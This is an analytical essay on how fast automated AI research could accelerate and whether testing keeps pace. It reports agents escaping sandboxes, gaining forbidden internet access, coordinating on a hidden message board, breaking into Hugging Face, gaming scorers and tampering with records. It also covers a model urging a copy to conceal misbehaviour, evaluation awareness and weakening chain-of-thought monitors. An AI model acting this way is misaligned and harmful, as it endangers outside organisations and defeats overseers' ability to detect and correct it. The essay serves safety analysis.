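It is less certain that *r* is above 1. Counting papers in one area misses ideas that come from another. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using data from OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. If computing power counts for two-thirds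 of the research input, *r* is about 0.96 by this method. But OpenAI also learns from academic researchers, whose numbers and computing power probably grew more slowly, and including them would raise the estimate.

The model is also doubtful at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research labour and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover.

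### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A growing AI workforce can keep speeding up progress if it can make up for a shortage of it by choosing experiments more carefully. But if every useful idea needs a large experiment, most of the new researchers will be waiting for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how easily computing power can replace researchers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by buying much more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly companies respond. If it is above 1, an intelligence explosion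 on fixed hardware is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, such an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could set one off without AI.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers was 2.58, so the two were easy to substitute. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

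Better software doesn't remove the second kind of limit. It lets the same experiment run on less computing power, but it also makes the best models more capable, so experiments have to grow to match them. A laboratory that can run ten such experiments a month on its existing chips can still run only ten after its software improves.

Neither answer is reliable. The data cover only 27 combinations of company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they admit it could badly distort the second result. Laboratories can also learn a lot from small experiments, as they did when they worked out scaling laws.

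In a middle case, extra researchers always help, but a lack of computing power makes them less useful. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide their estimates of *r* by about three, from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6. Progress on fixed hardware would then slow over time.

A limit on computing power might still leave room for a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which researchers and computing power are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. A laboratory limited by computing power could therefore still move far too fast for its safety tests.

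### Work that AI can't do and data it doesn't have

By Amdahl's law, research can't go ten times faster if more than a tenth of the work, measured by the time it takes now, stays at human speed. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 2026 that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could still produce an explosion. But they know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

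Researchers often name choosing what to work on as one of these tasks. Fifteen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI systems could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling which were good.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds much less to their ability to solve harder ones. The growth equation leaves out this difference because it counts a million copies of a mediocre researcher as a million researchers. On the other hand, better software might make each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper to run, and one brilliant researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones. That would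 make *r* higher than estimated.

A shortage of data could also slow AI progress, but much more in some subjects than in others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by learning from their own work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI system can write many mathematics problems, keep the answers that pass a check and use them to train the next model. In biology, checking a model's answer may require an experiment that takes weeks.

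AI systems might therefore become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before they are superhuman at everything else. Chan and colleagues think this would give society more time to respond. But programming is also the skill a model needs most to break out of a laboratory's computers, so an intelligence explosion limited to these fields could still be dangerous.

### Training runs and generation time

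Training runs of three months or more are hard to reconcile with the estimate of a tenfold pace within 17 months, in which the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. A laboratory that needed a new training run for each doubling would fall behind this schedule almost at once. To keep up, it would have to get several doublings out of each run, improve existing models between runs, or make the runs much shorter. Forethought notes that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so shorter runs are plausible. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far any of these methods could go.

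The philosopher Toby Ord shows why the length of each step matters in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects this to happen, partly because real improvements arrive in steps. Ord calls the time from one improved system to the next the *generation time*.

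He proves that a system can reach an infinite level in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the infinite series is over in four years. If each doubling takes at least a month, however, only a finite number can fit into those four years. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each step is larger than the last, but it can't reach an infinite level in a finite time.

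Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. He describes a plausible sequence in which progress starts at its human pace, accelerates as automation shortens each step, settles into a much faster but steady exponential once the steps can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off.

If automated research made AI progress ten times faster, without any further acceleration, people would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year. The worry about time limits therefore applies if AI progress speeds up enough relative to human testing, for long enough, even if *r* is not above 1.

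### Six weeks of testing

Suppose a developer takes six weeks to evaluate a model. At ten times today's pace, AI advances as much in those six weeks as it now does in 60, so by the time the results are ready, the developer could be using systems nearly 14 months ahead of the one it tested. If only software progress speeds up tenfold and computing power grows as usual, the gap is still about 33 weeks.

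If every improvement needs a new three-month training run, the next model takes at least 13 weeks, however fast research goes. The developer can finish two rounds of testing and correction in that time.

The time limit would be much less severe, but each model would be a much bigger advance over the last. At the tenfold pace, three months would bring two and a half years of progress at today's rate, and the developer would be judging a new model with tests last tried on a model that far behind. Results on the old model would be weaker evidence about the new one, which would make the first-try worry worse. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

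If the laboratory also improved its models every few days between main runs, each step would be small, which would help findings from one version transfer to the next. But no version would stay in use long enough for a six-week evaluation.

A laboratory can keep its tests from falling behind by refusing to use a new model for research until the model has passed them. Testing then becomes part of the generation time, which rises from 13 weeks to 19, so the laboratory produces about a third fewer generations each year. The delay matters more as research speeds up. At the tenfold pace, a laboratory that waits six weeks loses more than a year of progress at today's rate, and a rival that skips the tests can use that time to catch up or pull ahead.

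### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In July 2026, nine economists, including Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress without more people or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues rely on this work in judging that AI has not yet reached that point. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numbers a very loose first draft, and the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

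Naam is more confident that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger, even with AI doing all the research. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, expects each extra agent and chip to add more repetition and waste, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

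One of Naam's arguments in September was that AI progress had not yet sped up. By November this was harder to defend. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an essay on the blog Noahpinion, describes a METR report on research inside Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged it may now be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. In September the company had still reported no sustained doubling due to AI.

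METR's finding is important evidence that the loop has started to matter, but outsiders can't check it properly because it relies on unpublished Anthropic data and the company's own index of AI capability. The finding is also consistent with Naam's main claim, since AI could double the pace of research once and still be too weak to double it again. The same essay cites an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

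Better measurements may not settle the question soon. Ord points out that returns to research over a limited period can't show whether an explosion is under way, because they may rise or fall later. A small error also makes a big difference when *r* is near 1. He suggests that companies also report their generation times, which are easier to observe and would show how much time is left for testing.

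### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before much of this evidence existed. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the 25 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 held both views. Researchers mentioned computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

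Interviewees worried about speed mainly because AI might develop faster than people could understand or control it, a fear raised in 17 interviews. One researcher at a leading company disagreed with the usual picture of a sudden start and expected a much more gradual change.

In 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. The company researchers had watched models improve firsthand and remembered earlier objections that turned out to be wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have a reason to impress investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, partly by looking for authors who had written about self-improvement, so the interviews are better evidence of the kinds of disagreement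 that exist than of how common each view is.

The best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems learn to do AI research and then improve themselves until they reach superintelligence in 2027. Josephson (2025) observed in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that such a takeoff may depend on whether better algorithms alone can produce a rapid series of advances. The estimates of *r* and the argument about computing power address the same question.

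The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but thinks the group has gone too far. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He warns that a small change in how quickly progress accelerates can move such dates a long way, so people need plans that work whether it happens in 2027 or later.

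Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in 2018. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

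## What testing caught and missed in 2025 and 2026

Rapid progress is less dangerous if developers can still find and correct faults quickly. The models they tested in 2025 and 2026 already did part of the work of AI research, so those years offer the best evidence so far on whether testing can keep up. Developers found many faults, but some of their tests stopped producing usable results, and one serious fault continued for weeks after people at OpenAI first saw signs of it.

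### Tests that ran out of range

METR measures time horizons with software tasks that skilled people have also done. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks in mid-2026, which took people from a few minutes to a day. A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which that rate reaches 50%.

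Time-horizon estimates work well if the model fails many of the longer tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The range was wide, but narrow enough for METR to conclude that the model was a low-risk step beyond the previous one.

By May 2026 METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, because it had few tasks of that length. If a suite has only five such tasks, one lucky success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Long tasks are also expensive to add. METR would have to pay for six weeks of skilled work to time three people on one two-week task.

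METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR's estimate for the model depends greatly on how it treats these attempts.

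| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the gap is about a year and a half of progress. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

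METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That judgement was probably right. But people who worry about a sudden jump in abilities want a test that would reveal one, and an argument from the trend works only if no jump has happened.

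In November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would outgrow a test suite with ten times the range in about a year. If progress were ten times faster, they would outgrow it in about five weeks.

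AI systems can't yet take over building better tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So for now, people have to design new tests at their own pace while AI systems speed up much of the work that makes the old tests obsolete.

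A long time horizon may also exaggerate what a model can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a computer can mark are much tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks there. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, the tests make automated research look closer than it is. That error is safer than the opposite one, but it still means that test results transfer poorly to real work.

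### Models that recognise a test

Tests give developers too little information once a model passes all of them. They can also give developers the wrong information if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises no tests, developers will measure a rate of 10%. If it recognises half of them, they will measure 5%, and if it recognises nine in ten, 1%. The drop from 10% to 1% would look like a tenfold improvement, even though the model behaved just as badly in real use.

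METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a substantial amount about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This does not prove that the model behaved well to impress METR. It cheated a great deal, and quite openly, which a model trying to look good would not do.

For that reason METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring. If OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it could probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to be aligned. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

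Yudkowsky had raised the same worry about training a model against a detector. METR thinks outsiders running an ordinary test before release can't tell whether a model is behaving better or concealing bad behaviour better, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR did its own evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review, and it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

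### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives testers one way to tell good behaviour from concealment. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other AI systems read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions or faults. If a model writes that it should behave well because this looks like a test, a monitor can flag the result.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommended further work on monitoring models' reasoning, but warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. By December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed a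 way to measure how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning, because they thought new training methods, new data or larger models could make it less informative.

The method depends on how developers train the model. If they reward it only for its results, it has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. If they also punish it for writing down bad intentions, it may learn not to write them down. OpenAI therefore tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. It also hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make that text presentable.

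In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, so it's harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning itself.
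- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning down. A monitor can't read a step that the model never writes.

OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this weakness as reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. The second cause removes that reassurance. The third could matter even if developers train their models perfectly, since it comes from making the underlying models better.

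Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, for example by combining the written reasoning with measurements taken inside the network. He also explains that OpenAI badly needs monitoring because researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, or how a model will extend what it learned in training to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considers the ability to check alignment methods by experiment arguably more important than the methods themselves.

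In 2014, MIRI wanted theory to come first because tests alone could not show how a system would behave in new conditions. Pachocki agrees that the theory is missing but relies on tests because he has no alternative. This is reasonable only if the tests are good enough, and the one he relies on most is getting weaker.

He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It may well be, but weaker monitoring makes this harder to confirm. Suppose a monitor finds 90 bad acts by one model, which is 90% of the total, and 45 by the next. If it still catches 90%, the new model committed only 50 bad acts, and the improvement is real. But if it now catches only 45%, the new model committed 100, the same as before. To find out which is true, OpenAI would have to measure how much the monitor misses, perhaps by testing it on models with known faults, and those faults would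 have to resemble the ones a capable model might hide.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious failure of 2026 happened in July, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could attack computer systems. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from other systems, and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They escaped, communicated with each other without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

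According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on a research model the company never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. The trouble began during training, about two months before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a file | 0 |
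| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | 14 |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents brings down a shared internal service | 53 |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident and begins repairs | 54 |
| 8 July | Agents re-establish their message board and regain internet access | 57 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 65 |
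| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 69 |

A team at OpenAI saw part of the problem in late May, long before the alert, when it noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. But the staff who led the response in July did not understand that agents were communicating through the board, or why that mattered. They fixed the security flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, but agents found new flaws almost at once.

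OpenAI also learned of the attack on Hugging Face after Hugging Face did. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

The alert came 68 days after the first message, about as long as the roughly ten weeks between METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and OpenAI's first release of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The problem therefore lasted nearly a whole model generation before OpenAI recognised it. By 7 August, 19 days after the alert, the company was already dealing with worrying test results from Astra.

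The same delay would span more models if development sped up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If OpenAI sped up as much and the interval between its models halved to five weeks, a 68-day delay would cover almost two generations. Each could help train the next before anyone understood the fault.

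### Why the agents did it

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and focused on 7 to 13 July, a week OpenAI had chosen. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

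The agents were trying to do well on the test. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many agents had far more time to reason than a customer's agent would get, and they rarely gave up.

According to Greenblatt, within four hours agents had found a cheat that gave them the answer to any task. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to count their solutions as legitimate, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so this work could not have raised their scores.

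The agents knew about the test and behaved worse because of it, which is a much stranger form of evaluation awareness than a model behaving well because it recognises a test. They were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them, so developers can't predict such behaviour from the real scoring rules alone.

The incident also provides some direct evidence about transfer. OpenAI trains agents to work together on certain tasks, and it believes this habit carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, as did attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the agents' tools. Training rewarded some of these attempts.

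The agents' restraint carried over much less evenly. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another rejected the idea because it might mean manipulating a person. Meanwhile, agents on the same board were breaking into a company's servers. Some agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but enough others continued for the break-in to go on. Pachocki cites the incident as an example of how training can instil one boundary and leave out others.

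This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour. However, the test conditions were unusually bad. In OpenAI's later tests of how readily a model would compromise its infrastructure, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A model that is fairly safe as a product can therefore be dangerous in a laboratory. This is a particular problem for automated AI research, much of which happens in laboratories before a product exists.

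### What OpenAI corrected

After the alert, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the research model and delayed its largest training runs. By August it had isolated its sandboxes more thoroughly and begun to reward models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. It also trained agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

The most important correction was to extend chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI already used it on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. If a severe alert goes off and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

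OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a large improvement on finding out a week afterwards. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so it may overstate how quickly they would catch something new.

Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. That is substantial, but a laboratory would lose far more by leaving its models idle. OpenAI also began to rewrite its main safety policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that the company had written most of it in December 2023, long before its models could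 carry out an attack like this. The weakness was not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its new safeguards.

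In September another research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, despite the work OpenAI had done over the summer. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended training of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the access to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. The later date seems more likely, because training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. If that date is correct, OpenAI paused training about a day after the incident, whereas it took 68 days to recognise the earlier problem.

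During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its own research systems. They found several, escaping from sandboxes, moving between systems and reaching the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported that it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It then restarted training without internet access. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

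A search like this is testing and iteration at their best, because developers look for faults while people are watching. But it also shows that developers can conclude little from having fixed every fault they know about. OpenAI had strengthened the same systems in July and August, and each new search found more faults. The company has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

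In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The two training pauses had followed incidents, but in this case testing found the fault before the public could use the model.

Shelving a release doesn't remove every danger, though. The research model behind the July incident was never going to be released, and it caused damage from inside the company. If OpenAI keeps using a shelved model for research, people outside the company are safer only to the extent that OpenAI can contain the model.

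### Successes or warnings?

The best case for iteration begins with how well people could recover from the incident. The agents copied data that nobody can make private again, but they did not affect OpenAI's customers, and the company could still shut them down, lock away the model and change how it trains the next one. It then published what had gone wrong and let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning, so other companies can learn from the incident without repeating it.

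The agents also misbehaved in fairly clumsy ways, leaving tens of thousands of messages, overloading a service and writing out their plans in text that people could read. This supports the hope, which Marks and Christiano had expressed in different ways, that AI systems will show dangerous tendencies before they are good at acting on them. The slow response in July was also partly due to ordinary mistakes, which companies can correct without a theory of intelligence. OpenAI had a suitable monitor but had not switched it on for these tests, and a team that had seen the signs in May had not raised a strong enough alarm.

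If they do, the time limit is a much less serious worry for this kind of fault. A developer with a working monitor could recognise the fault within hours and have most of the ten weeks between models left to find the cause and retrain.

The best argument for treating these events as warnings is that the successful corrections depended on visible faults. Investigators could explain the agents' motives because the agents had written them down, and OpenAI's faster response depends on the same kind of text. Pachocki expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they improve, and a 30-minute limit on responding to an alert helps only if the monitoring triggers one.

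OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". The smaller incident in September suggests that there will be at least a few more warnings. But they may be less informative, because a model that recognises tests more reliably and needs less written reasoning could have the same tendencies without leaving a record of them.

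The July repairs also show that a correction can look successful while leaving the cause of the problem in place. OpenAI's security team fixed the flaws it had found, the message board disappeared and testing resumed. But the agents still tended to look for ways around their limits, so the same problem came back within days.

On balance, these events are good evidence that iteration can still deal with faults that people can see and survive. They are much weaker evidence about a model that could do irreversible damage, because none of these systems could have resisted correction for long. But the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July, the day of the alert. A more capable group of agents with that access might have interfered with the monitoring or the training of the next model, and OpenAI would then have been using a compromised system to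 find out what had gone wrong.

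## Using AI to speed up alignment research, 2023 to 2026

The main reply to the argument is that AI could speed up correction as much as development. Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test and correct a model. If AI systems make that work ten times faster, it takes about four days. The developer can then complete as many rounds of correction per model as before, even if new models come out ten times as often.

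Christiano expected AI to speed up alignment research in this way, and Pachocki doubts that researchers without such help will soon understand how models generalise.

Using AI to speed up alignment research most directly addresses the time limit. It helps with the need to succeed on the first try only if faster research produces better tests or a better theory.

### OpenAI's superalignment plan

In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." They argued that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, notes that OpenAI planned to scale up its automated researcher with vast amounts of computing power. People would have to align only one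 system about as capable as themselves, which could then help them align stronger ones.

The team collapsed without reaching this goal. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and is still optimistic about the idea. He thinks building a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it, is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. In January 2026 he conceded that researchers were still working on "easy mode", because their models weren't yet superhuman.

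Sutskever and Leike had also contributed to a 2023 study by Collin Burns and colleagues, which recreated the supervision problem on a small scale. A weak AI model, standing in for people, supervised the training of a stronger one, which represented a future system smarter than its supervisors. Three years later, Leike and others at Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

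In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a student model with eight times as many parameters as its teacher. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, making some mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train the student on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

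Wen and colleagues measured success by how much of the performance gap each method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves if it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

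Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The comparison was uneven. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked a total of 112 hours, about a seventh as long as the agents. The human researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But people want an automated researcher to work long hours and try many ideas, so the result is still impressive.

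The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions to an automatic scorer as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answers were correct. Others trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On a separate set of coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the teacher's labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

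Results on new problems are therefore more informative than the 97%. Wen and colleagues applied the agents' best method to mathematics and coding, and it worked on both. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. This method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, compared with 97% for the best method. It improved Sonnet's result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they used the method poorly, since they tried only one way of getting the model to express its preferences. So far nobody has shown that the agents' success carries over to a full-sized model, though the best method might still work on one.

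### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment came closer to what developers do when they correct a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models in training runs of about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results, and the agents could build on each other's work.

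Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half of the gap to 1. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closes 50% of one gap and 8% of another gets 20%, whereas the ordinary average is 29%. A method that leaves even one benchmark no better than before gets zero.

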